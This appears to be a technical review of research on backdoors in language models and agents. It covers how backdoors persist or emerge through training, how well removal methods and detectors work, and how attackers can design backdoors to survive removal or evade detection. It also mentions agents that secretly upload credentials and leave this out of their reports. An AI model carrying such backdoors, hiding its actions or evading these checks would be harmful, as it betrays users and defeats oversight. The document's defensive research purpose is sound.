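In most experiments that start from a working backdoor, clean SFT weakens it. In Hu and colleagues' agents, however, Pass@32 rose during clean SFT, from 2.9% to 55.9% for the file-path trigger in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

Pretraining had taught the base model to associate a certain kind of path with a certain command, but not to answer a user's request with a command. Clean SFT taught it the format of a conversation between a user and an agent, which allowed the association to affect its replies. The experiments did not measure whether SFT also strengthened the association.

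This is a problem for a downstream team that tests a base model before building on it. Suppose the team knew both the trigger and the command, and tried each of about 1,000 triggered requests 32 times on the 4-billion-parameter base model. It would still have seen the command on only 1.3% of the requests in one of the three training runs, and on about 4% in another, inferring from the average across runs. In the third run, Pass@32 was already 85%, so testing a base model can sometimes reveal the backdoor, but the single-attempt ASR was only 11%. After clean SFT, Pass@32 was at least 84% in all three runs.

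Some backdoors cannot be tested before fine-tuning, even in principle. Souly and colleagues point out that a base model tends to continue harmful text with more harmful text, with or without a trigger. A backdoor for harmful compliance therefore becomes visible only after safety training has taught the model to refuse. Anthropic makes a similar point about backdoors that produce insecure code, which researchers can measure reliably only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

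Hu and colleagues' backdoors became visible as a side effect of ordinary training. Attackers can also design backdoors to emerge this way. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered the weights of small models so that a planted behaviour would stay dormant until a user fine-tuned them. Fine-tuning replaces the trigger, and the behaviour then appears on ordinary inputs.

One of their models, based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, slightly less than the original model's 4.4%. The table shows the results after 2,000 steps of training on four harmless datasets.

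| Fine-tuning data | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

The original model also became less safe, which is a known risk of fine-tuning. A team that compares its results only with what it expects from fine-tuning might therefore attribute the whole change to its own data. It would have to fine-tune a trusted version of the model on the same data to see how much of the change was unusual.

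Fine-tuning did not always activate the planted behaviour. Models that Gloaguen and colleagues altered to insert advertisements did so in up to 65.3% of responses after mathematics training, but in less than 1% after training on general instructions. *All-in-One* (2026) reports a similar contrast for an attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that wasn't designed around fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia text activated one version within 100 steps, with an ASR of 93%. Training on programming examples raised the ASR to 14% after 200 steps, but it fell back to zero by step 400.

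Once a dormant behaviour that needs no trigger becomes active, ordinary safety tests can catch it. A team that repeats its tests after fine-tuning has a good chance of noticing that the model now complies with most harmful requests. Repeating the tests helps much less when the behaviour still needs a secret trigger after fine-tuning, as with Hu and colleagues' agents or the dormant backdoor in an image model that *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes.

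### Model size and other limits

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, ASR rose with model size for both triggers, and they expect production models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable. They trained all three sizes on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, so the comparison is cleaner than most. But results varied widely between training runs. With the file path trigger in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Pass@32 after RL ranged from 24% to 84%, and an attacker who only poisons the data can't control which result they get.

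It is also unclear whether the larger models kept the backdoor better or learned it better in the first place. The ASR after pretraining can't settle this, because the base models could not yet express what they had learned. The differences between sizes were already large after SFT and changed little in the later stages, so whatever favours larger models seems to take effect by the end of SFT.

Other studies report mixed results on the effect of model size. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the backdoor that makes a model repeat its prompt, but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. Souly and colleagues found that model size had almost no effect on the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, but they did not test how size affects the backdoor's survival through later training. The software-agent experiments,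 which planted backdoors after pretraining, showed no consistent trend with size.

Hu and colleagues' attack also needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. Their poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000. All five of their runs with 250 documents had a Pass@32 of 0% after every stage of clean training. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent had a Pass@32 of 1.4%, but it ran the command in only 0.07% of single attempts.

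These smaller runs also do not show that the number of documents decides the outcome for this behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, Pass@32 after RL was 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain the difference, but it is still a reason not to apply Souly and colleagues' result to agents yet.

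For the weaker backdoors, Pass@32 is far higher than the single-attempt rate. The RL tasks also gave the agent only one turn, whereas a deployed agent may take dozens. The researchers left out the shorter round of training on selected high-quality data that many developers, including Olmo 3's, add after the main part of pretraining. That round could weaken a backdoor or have no effect on it.

Finally, the target behaviour in both main studies was simple: gibberish, a change of language, or one fixed command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could plant a behaviour that the model has to work out each time, such as inserting a subtle security flaw suited to the program it is editing.

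## Attempts to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

A downstream team that knew the trigger could train against the backdoor by adding the trigger to ordinary prompts and pairing them with normal answers. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which studies the removal of backdoors with known triggers, counts a removal as successful when the repaired model answers a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent and its answers to ordinary prompts stay the same.

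A team that doesn't know the trigger can check only the second condition. It also has no triggered prompts to train on. Removal methods for this situation differ mainly in what they use in place of those prompts.

### Planting a second backdoor and unlearning it

One idea is to plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that it stops responding to the unknown one too. Huang and colleagues tested this on their tool-using Qwen3 agents:

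1. They played the attacker and planted a backdoor, A. Its trigger was a feature such as the user's location, network address or language, and its target behaviour was a harmful action such as deleting a file or transferring money.
2. They then played the defender and fine-tuned the agent to learn a second backdoor, B, with a different trigger and a different action.
3. Finally, they unlearned B by training the agent to behave well when B's trigger appeared, and tested A again.

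A real defender would give B a harmless action. In these experiments, B's actions came from the same list of harmful actions as A's, but the agents ran in a test environment.

The researchers ran the first two steps on 115 pairs of backdoors. They had trained the agent to output a set phrase for each type of trigger, so they could also record whether it recognised A's trigger.

| Outcome after planting B | What happened when A's trigger appeared | Runs |
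|---|---|---|
| Erased | ASR below 5%, and the agent usually didn't recognise the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted | ASR of at most 5%, but the agent recognised the trigger at least half the time | 19 |
| Partly kept | Results between the other categories | 10 |
| Fully kept | ASR of at least 50% | 15 |
| Not counted | The agent failed to learn B | 15 |

The published erasure rate of 56% therefore covers only the 100 runs in which the agent learned B. A defender would notice the other 15 failures, because anyone who knows B's trigger can test it.

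A's trigger set off B's action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 runs classed as "rerouted". In the other 11, the agent still recognised the trigger but took B's action less often or not at all. The count of 56 erased runs is also slightly too high, because in some of them the agent no longer announced A's trigger but still took B's action.

When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, A never fully survived. Huang and colleagues suggest that B overwrote a shared link between the announcement and the action. This pattern may not hold outside the experiment, because a real attacker has no reason to make an agent announce its trigger.

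The researchers then trained the agent to unlearn B in 40 runs. In 22 of them, the agent learned to ignore B's trigger and carry on with the task, and A's ASR ended below 5% in 21. In the other 18, it learned to acknowledge the trigger but decline the harmful action, and A's ASR ended below 5% in 14. The first kind of training lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

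These 40 runs over-represent backdoors that planting B had already weakened, so they don't show how often unlearning removes a full-strength backdoor. The researchers also don't report what happened to A after the same amount of training on clean data alone, so some of the erasure may have come from the extra training rather than from B.

### Why unlearning one backdoor can affect another

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, researchers trained copies of each backdoored model for 20 steps on web text. The control copy was trained only on ordinary text, and its backdoors kept working. For the other copies, 1% of the samples contained one known trigger followed by the text's normal continuation. This weakened several backdoors with other triggers.

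To find out why some backdoors responded and others didn't, the researchers measured how much each part of the model changed its activity on triggered text during unlearning. They then compared two unlearning runs by adding up the differences, part by part:

distance = |change₁ in part 1 − change₂ in part 1| + |change₁ in part 2 − change₂ in part 2| + …

Suppose a model has two parts, and removing the attacker's backdoor would change them by 0.6 and 0.1. A run that changes them by 0.5 and 0.2 is at a distance of 0.2 from that removal, because each part's change differs by 0.1. A run that changes them by 0.1 and 0.6 is at a distance of 1.0, although the total change is 0.7 in both runs.

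Unlearning one backdoor suppressed another only when this distance became small. The ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR averaged 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. The calculation includes many steps from each run, so part of the correlation reflects the progress of training.

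The effect also occurred in Gaperon, a model family whose developers had planted language-switching backdoors during pretraining. Unlearning either the French or the German backdoor removed the other.

A defender can't use the distance to check an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires comparison with a successful removal of that backdoor. The eight triggers also all consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore phrases of that form, which would not help against a trigger such as a file path.

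*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes the same procedure of planting a backdoor and then removing it, based on the finding that backdoors for the same task can change a model's internals in very similar ways even when their triggers differ. A defender who relied on this similarity would still have to guess the task.

Backdoors may also compete for the same parts of a model. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted four useful backdoors, one of which unlocked restricted answers, in each of several models. All four worked almost perfectly together in Llama and Qwen models, but in a Gemma model, the one that unlocked answers became much less reliable when combined with the other three.

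The competition between A and B doesn't seem to involve the same individual weights. In eight of their agents, Huang and colleagues compared the 1,000 weights that changed most when they planted A with the 1,000 that changed most when they planted B. The two lists shared at most four weights, whether or not A had survived.

### Several unknown backdoors in one model

An attacker can plant more than one backdoor in case some are removed. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, adding a new backdoor erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. Most of the extra survivors were rerouted or only partly kept.

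In the realistic test, where the defender knew none of the original triggers, unlearning the new backdoor still removed the original ones in 19 of 21 cases.

The researchers also tried an easier version in which the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that backdoor directly. This cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors: all 18 in the sets of three, 30 of 36 in the sets of four, and 4 of 6 in the pairs. Unlearning a backdoor triggered by a network address was the least effective at clearing the others, and in one case left another backdoor with an attack success rate of 100%.

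The attacker needs only one backdoor to survive. If each backdoor had an independent 87% chance of being cleared, the chance of clearing all of the other three in a set of four would be about 65%. The true chance could be higher because the failures were concentrated in a few cases, but even with a high average clearance rate, the attacker has a reasonable chance that at least one backdoor survives.

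### Recognition without the target behaviour

The agents that learned to acknowledge B's trigger but decline its action showed that a model can still recognise a trigger after training has stopped the target behaviour. An attacker, or later training by accident, might then only have to reconnect the trigger to an action instead of teaching the model the whole association again.

It is less clear whether a model still recognizes an *unknown* trigger after cleaning. Huang and colleagues examined the internals of only one cleaned agent, which still had traces of the original trigger. But before the cleaning, tokens related to that trigger were also prominent when the agent received an ordinary input and behaved normally, so the traces don't prove that the cleaned agent could still distinguish the trigger from other inputs.

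The researchers also calibrated their method on 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and cleaning data, whereas the original version used about 1,000 general texts. This difference may have made trigger-related tokens more visible. A more direct test would compare how much training it takes to restore the backdoor with how much it takes to plant the same backdoor in a model that never had it.

Research on removing dangerous knowledge from models has run into a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

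### Training for consistency between layers

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that tries to remove a backdoor without needing a second one. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers for every token to the next. The researchers observed that these numbers usually change smoothly from layer to layer, but change more abruptly when the input to a backdoored model contains its trigger. The method trains the model to keep the changes smooth.

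The method measures inconsistency as the average of

1 − cos(output of a layer, output of the previous layer)

over all tokens and layers. This is 0 when consecutive outputs point in the same direction. Since the defender has no triggered inputs, CROW takes clean text and slightly shifts the numbers that represent each token, in the direction that most increases the inconsistency. It then trains the model to minimise

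ordinary loss + α × inconsistency on the shifted text

where α sets the importance of smoothness.

The reasoning is that a trigger starts as a small disturbance and grows as it passes through the layers. A disturbance that grew by 10% at each of 32 layers would end up about 21 times its original size, while one that grew by 1% at each layer would end up less than 1.4 times its original size.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, used a related idea for image classifiers. They imitated the effect of a trigger by disturbing the neurons instead of the input, then trained the classifier to give the correct label anyway.

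Min and colleagues tested CROW on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using 100 clean examples and less than four minutes of training on one processor. The table shows the ASR for two tests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Quantisation means storing the weights at lower precision.

| Backdoor | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantisation | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
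| Biased sentiment, average of five attacks | 33.2% | 10.2% | 14.6% | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| Refusing triggered requests, one attack | 94.5% | 98.5% | 81.7% | 46.1% | 19.6% |

CROW also reduced the ASR from 73% to 3% for a backdoor that made a 13-billion-parameter coding model insert a line of code. CROW's effect on ordinary performance varied. On a ten-point scale of answer quality, one backdoored Llama model's score rose from 2.7 to 3.8, while a Mistral model's fell from 5.2 to 4.5.

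The comparison with clean fine-tuning is biased in CROW's favour because the fine-tuning used only 100 examples. Three of the five sentiment backdoors were also weak, with an initial attack success rate below 20%, and clean fine-tuning alone eliminated two of them.

Increasing α by 1 reduced the refusal backdoor's attack success rate from 19.6% to below 3%, but the researchers could measure this only because they knew the trigger. A downstream team without that knowledge would have to choose α without being able to tell whether the backdoor still worked on about one in five triggered requests.

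### Steering the model while it runs

Another approach, *activation steering*, leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to a model's internal activity each time it runs. In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) reported an attempt to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

"Abliterated" models, whose makers have removed the tendency to refuse requests, have raised concern. More than 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face have the word in their names, and most come from individuals. The weights of every abliterated model differ from those of the original, so a difference is not in itself a sign of a backdoor.

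The researchers derived a general direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to build a detector for backdoored models. Steering along this direction was no better at switching off the backdoor than steering along random directions. They also found no single adjustment that switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger needed to build it.

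Steering a model in random directions is a useful comparison because a strong enough disturbance can stop almost any behaviour, including useful ones. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. A team that relied only on such tests could therefore believe it had repaired a model when it had damaged it.

### Attackers who prepare for removal

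Attackers can test their backdoors against published removal methods before release, just as they can against safety training. Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that attackers could make a backdoor more likely to survive through their choice of teacher, the model that produces the recordings used to plant it. Five backdoors planted with recordings from Kimi K2.5 survived the planting of B with an ASR of 54% to 77%. When the researchers planted the same five with recordings from Qwen3.7-Max, four disappeared after B was planted, although both versions had started with an ASR of 100%.

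The comparison is small and starts from the most persistent cases, so chance could explain part of the difference. Still, the attacker can try several teachers, and the defender can't tell which one the attacker used.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* warns that more sophisticated attackers could design backdoors whose removal requires unusual internal changes, so that unlearning a typical backdoor would not affect them. The backdoors that produced a fixed text already resisted in this way without being designed to.

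CROW depends on triggers causing abrupt changes between layers. The six attacks in its main experiments were existing attacks or adaptations of them, so none was designed to avoid such changes. The essay *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoored models trained to have the same internal activity on triggered inputs as clean models. The match can't be perfect at every layer, because the model would then give the same answers as a clean one, but even an approximate match might leave CROW with little to correct.

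Few studies have directly tested backdoor removal in language models against attackers who prepared for it. Until more do, it makes sense to treat success rates against unprepared attackers as upper limits.

### What a team can conclude after treatment

A team that plants and unlearns its own backdoor can confirm that this backdoor is gone, but learns little about the unknown one from doing so. In all 40 unlearning runs by Huang and colleagues, the attack success rate (ASR) of the planted backdoor, B, fell to 2% or less, so a team that could measure only B would have judged every run a success. In five of those runs, the ASR of the unknown backdoor, A, remained at 5% or more.

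A team that doesn't know the trigger has to base its confidence in a removal method on how often the method has worked on other models. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a backdoor, and that the method removes 80% of backdoors like the one it fears. The chance that a working backdoor remains is then 10% × 20%, or 2%. If the attacker has selected a backdoor that survives the method, the 80% figure no longer applies and the chance could stay close to 10%.

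Searching the treated model for backdoors also doesn't reliably show whether any remain. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods for drawing out hidden behaviour and found that none worked reliably.

A team could better estimate how well a removal method works by rehearsing it on backdoors planted for the purpose. One group would plant several kinds of backdoor in copies of a similar model, and another would apply the method without knowing the triggers. The first group could then measure how much of each backdoor remained. The result would apply only to backdoors like those planted, but it would come from the team's own settings and a model similar to its own.

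The order of training also matters. Ordinary training revived the suppressed backdoor in the pirate-trained Llama models. The experiments by Huang and colleagues ended with unlearning, so they don't show whether the cleaned agents would stay clean after further training. A team that plans more fine-tuning has reason to do it before the removal treatment, and to do a trial run of both steps in that order.

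## Tests of methods for detecting a backdoor

A team that doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that a removal treatment worked, and the model may never have had a backdoor, so it would help to check for one first. Some detection methods only *flag* a model as probably having a backdoor. Others try to recover the trigger, which gives the team a candidate it can add to fresh prompts to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

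The choice of method depends on what the defender has.

| What the defender has | What the defender can do | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and read the outputs | A flag, or a string that causes bad behaviour |
| The weights | Also examine gradients and internal activity | A flag, or a list of candidate triggers |
| The weights and a reference model | Look for differences between the two models | Words or topics that hint at the backdoor |
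| A view of the model's actions in use | Check each action before it takes effect | A blocked action |

### Queries only

The simplest way to search for a trigger is to add candidate strings to ordinary prompts, one at a time, and count how often the model misbehaves. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this on a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models made from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, writing in a very negative tone and criticising one famous person. Triggers ranged from a single token to a style of slang. For every configuration, the researchers also trained a control without the poisoned examples.

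In one test, researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the true trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, which produced about 3.6 million responses for one model. They then ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

Some of the backdoors hardly worked, which would explain some of the misses. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the strongest backdoor for a negative tone had an attack success rate of only 8%. In other cases, too many strings other than the trigger produced the same behaviour. On one Qwen model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates flipped the label, so ranking first did not set the trigger apart. On an OLMo model with the same task, the trigger ranked 23rd. Hughes and colleagues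 say that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but it also works only if most other strings don't produce the same behaviour.

A real audit would be harder, because the defender wouldn't know the trigger and so couldn't make sure it was on the list. This is least of a problem for single-token triggers, since the defender could test every token in the vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token strings, and testing each on 150 prompts would take 1.5 trillion responses. There are 100,000 times as many three-token strings. A list of short strings would also miss triggers such as a topic or the length of the input.

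The researchers also inserted each candidate where the attacker had placed the trigger during training. It is unclear how much this helped. The trigger's position made little difference in the chat models that Li and colleagues used to test their pruning method, and words other than the original trigger also set off the backdoor in those models. But position made a large difference in the 7-billion-parameter coding agent from Zhan and colleagues. Finally, a defender can use the look-up to count successes only if they know which behaviour to look for.

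Two other methods are designed to work without guessing the trigger. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that a backdoored model picks up another backdoor more easily than a clean model does. BAIT reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger, using the next-token probabilities that some interfaces provide. It assumes that this output is a fixed text.

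In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested ICLScan and BAIT on models they had trained to repeat a hostile phrase after a trigger. ICLScan detected the backdoor in 13 of 36 models, even when its prompts contained the exact phrase. BAIT's detection rate was 43%, 92% and 77% in three model families, and its runs on a fourth did not finish within 24 hours. Both methods did worse than their original papers had reported.

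### The weights

A defender who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to a string would make bad behaviour more likely, instead of guessing. Hughes and colleagues tested three methods that do this. The best known, greedy coordinate gradient, starts with five tokens and keeps replacing them to raise the probability that the model's answer begins with a compliant phrase.

None of the three recovered a planted trigger. They produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead, although the paper doesn't break this result down by model. This is probably because any string that makes the model comply counts as a success in the search, and a chat model usually has many such strings but only one planted trigger.

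The researchers then looked for a way to tell triggers from jailbreaks. They measured how strongly small changes to the input affect the connection between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. If σ is the size of this effect, each candidate string gets the ratio

ρ = σ with the candidate ÷ σ without it

A fall in σ from 10 to 2 would give a ratio of 0.2. Most planted triggers had ratios of 0.8 or less, while most other strings with a high attack success rate had higher ratios. The paper uses a threshold of 0.70 in its description of the method but 0.80 in its results, so the right threshold for a new model is uncertain. The ratio can also only sort candidate triggers that the defender already has.

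Triggers based on a theme were easier to find than triggers that were exact strings. In a Llama model whose trigger was a set of names for one US politician, the names of two others activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time, although neither was in the poisoned data. A defender who tried various politicians' names would have found this backdoor without guessing the right politician.

#### Microsoft's scanner

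Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, get their candidates from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models often repeat the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner, published in February 2026, works in four steps:

1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
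2. **Find common fragments.** It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and joins the pieces of text that recur within a group. It keeps the fragments from the largest group.
3. **Score the fragments.** It cuts them into strings of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each string in front of a few test prompts and gives it a score based on three signatures of a trigger. The ten strings with the lowest scores become the candidates.
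4. **Test the candidates.** It adds each one to further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The three signatures describe what happens inside a backdoored model when the trigger is present. *Attention* determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the tokens of the user's request draw very little on the trigger, as though the model were processing the two separately. The model's output also becomes more predictable, and it differs from what the model would otherwise have written. For backdoors with a fixed output, the score is

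0.2 × attention to the string + 0.6 × entropy of the output + 0.2 × probability term

averaged over the test prompts. *Entropy* measures unpredictability. If the model is equally likely to choose any of eight tokens, the entropy is 3 bits, and if it gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. The probability term is low when the string makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

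For the final test, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. It flags the model if a candidate increases the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find backdoors that insert security flaws into code, the researchers instead flagged a model if a candidate more than doubled the share of insecure programs.

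| Models tested | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoored to repeat a fixed phrase | 36 of 41 |
| Backdoored to write insecure code | 5 of 6 |
| Clean, tested for a fixed output | 0 of 13 |

This scanner caught 31 of the 36 models, compared with 13 for ICLScan. For two of the five models this scanner missed in the fixed-phrase test, the trigger was not among the selected fragments. For the other three, the scoring ranked pieces of the hostile phrase above the trigger.

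The method raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold. The researchers report no results from clean models for the insecure-code test. This matters because one of the five detections in that test relied on a string that looked nothing like the trigger. They interpret the string as an approximate trigger, but it was a piece of code and might have made a clean model's programs less secure too.

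The scanner can search for a backdoor without knowledge of the target behaviour, but its final test needs a measure suited to that behaviour. A comparison of short answers would probably miss an agent that answers normally and runs one extra command. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, may miss other kinds and should be one of several defences. The scanner also requires the model files, so it can't scan a model that a company offers only through an interface.

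The method depends mainly on the model having memorised its poisoned training examples. In the fixed-phrase test, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, and the researchers scanned the poisoned models without first training them further on clean data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports less success with the extraction step, finding only weak evidence that a model backdoored for the study had memorised the poisoned examples. An attacker who uses fewer poisoned examples, or more varied ones, may leave less to extract. A team also has to repeat any scan after fine-tuning, because some backdoors appear only then.

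#### The TrojAI programme

Much of the earlier work on detection came from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Competing teams built detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), divides the detectors into two main groups.

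*Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. *Trigger inversion* works backwards from bad behaviour to find an input that causes it. It takes far more computation than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger.

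This seems to conflict with ToxScreen, where gradient search, also a form of trigger inversion, failed. The type of model probably explains the difference. TrojAI covered many image and text classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs, so a defender can look for a trigger for each one. A language model can produce any text. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models.

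The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. A model trained on images of cows that are mostly standing on grass may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Finding an input that reliably causes bad behaviour therefore doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, although the team may want to reject the model anyway.

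#### Probes on internal activity

A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' activity down into many features, some of which separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. These features did not always control the change of language, so a feature that detects a backdoor well may be useless for turning it off.

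To build probes like these, the defender must already have prompts with the trigger. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it could build a probe for sleeper agents from general pairs of contrasting statements, without any triggered examples. As Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, using such a probe still requires prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe is therefore better suited to watching a model in use, where the attacker supplies the trigger, than to checking a model before release.

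### A reference model

A team that has both the suspect model and its base model can examine what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Two of the backdoors made the model mention whales, one after a secret string and the other in any conversation about classical music.

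Their best method compares weights. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's in the matrices that add information to the model's running state, then splits the difference into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern that the changed weights respond to, u is what they add when the pattern appears, and σ is the strength of the response. The method takes the parts with the largest σ at each layer and estimates which words each u would make the model more or less likely to write. For a whale backdoor, "whale" should be near the top of the list of more likely words.

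The researchers tested 12 settings, half of them with backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary inputs. In 11 settings, a word that hinted at the backdoor ranked in the top ten of about 72,500 words and word pieces. But the researchers had chosen which words would count in advance, based on what each backdoor did. A real auditor, who didn't know what the backdoor did, would have to notice that "whale" was odd among nine other words.

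Other methods compare the two models' outputs or internal activity on ordinary text. The results for the secret-string whale backdoor show that these methods have different weaknesses. Each number is the best rank of any whale-related word, so 1 is ideal.

| Version of the backdoor | Comparing weights | Comparing outputs | Comparing activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary inputs | 1 | 8,582 | 368 |
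| Internal units rearranged without changing the outputs | 101 | 1 | 2 |
| Planted only in matrices that the method ignores | 261 | 1 | 1 |

No single method worked against every form of hiding, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using methods of both kinds. They did not test a backdoor that combined these forms of hiding, and they note that attackers can in principle make backdoors undetectable.

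Each backdoored model also had a control, which was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For most controls, the method produced no words that suggested a backdoor. But for one version of the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, which ordinary safety training also does.

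Another of their methods looks for the trigger by finding which tokens the changed weights respond to most. The trigger, or a word from its topic, ranked first or second in four of six models. These words also ranked highly in the controls, so the defender still has to test whether a candidate causes the behaviour. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in these experiments. A backdoor that made up a smaller share of a large, mostly legitimate dataset might not be among the strongest changes to the weights.

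In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) looked for a single internal feature that responds only to the trigger. The model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database queries when the prompt gave a certain year. Every input that the best feature picked out contained the trigger (100% precision), but it picked out a quarter of the triggered inputs (25% recall).

Recall was low because of how Kumar set up the test. Each feature could flag only its top 5% of 2,500 inputs, or 125, and 500 inputs contained the trigger, so recall could not exceed 25%. The bigger limitation is that Kumar chose the best of several thousand features using labels that showed which inputs had the trigger. A defender without those labels would not know which feature to trust.

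#### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The suspect model's exact base model is not always available. *Activation-matched fine-tuning* instead starts with a similar, trusted public model and trains it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a broad set of test prompts and looks for remaining differences.

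*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a test with 518 groups of ten prompts. For each group, the researchers calculated

z = (average difference for the group − average for ordinary prompts) ÷ standard deviation for ordinary prompts

and treated anything above 1.645 as unusual. In all eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger stood out clearly, with z between 7 and 205.

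A defender doesn't have prompts with the trigger, so the scores for related prompts matter more. One backdoor responded to users who expressed an obsession with a certain series of novels. Ordinary prompts about the novels had a z of 6.1, and prompts that expressed an obsession with some other fictional series had a z of 2.7. An auditor who read the highest-scoring groups would have had a good clue to the trigger. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no related prompts, and the researchers don't expect their method to find it on its own. They added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

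They then tried to evade their own method by training the backdoored model to stay close to the trusted one. They conclude that this can't hide a backdoor without sacrificing it, but one of their results suggests otherwise. In that version, the group of prompts about the novels fell from 1st to 31st place and its z fell to 1.64, just below the threshold, while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. The backdoor also fired on 8% of inputs where it shouldn't have, which made it easier for users to notice, but an attacker who needs only one success might accept that.

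Hughes and colleagues tried a similar disguise in ToxScreen. Backdoors that produce a negative tone kept an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 68%, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which the training ruined. The ASR of backdoors that produce harmful compliance fell from 39% to 9%. Hiding a backdoor from a comparison therefore lowers its ASR more for some target behaviours than for others.

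### The model's actions in use

A defender can also leave the model alone and check what it tries to do. *SilentCall* tests this on agents that uploaded the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached a chosen year. When the agents gave their most likely output, their replies never mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the original model the same action and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. A backdoored agent's report of its own work is therefore not a reliable check.

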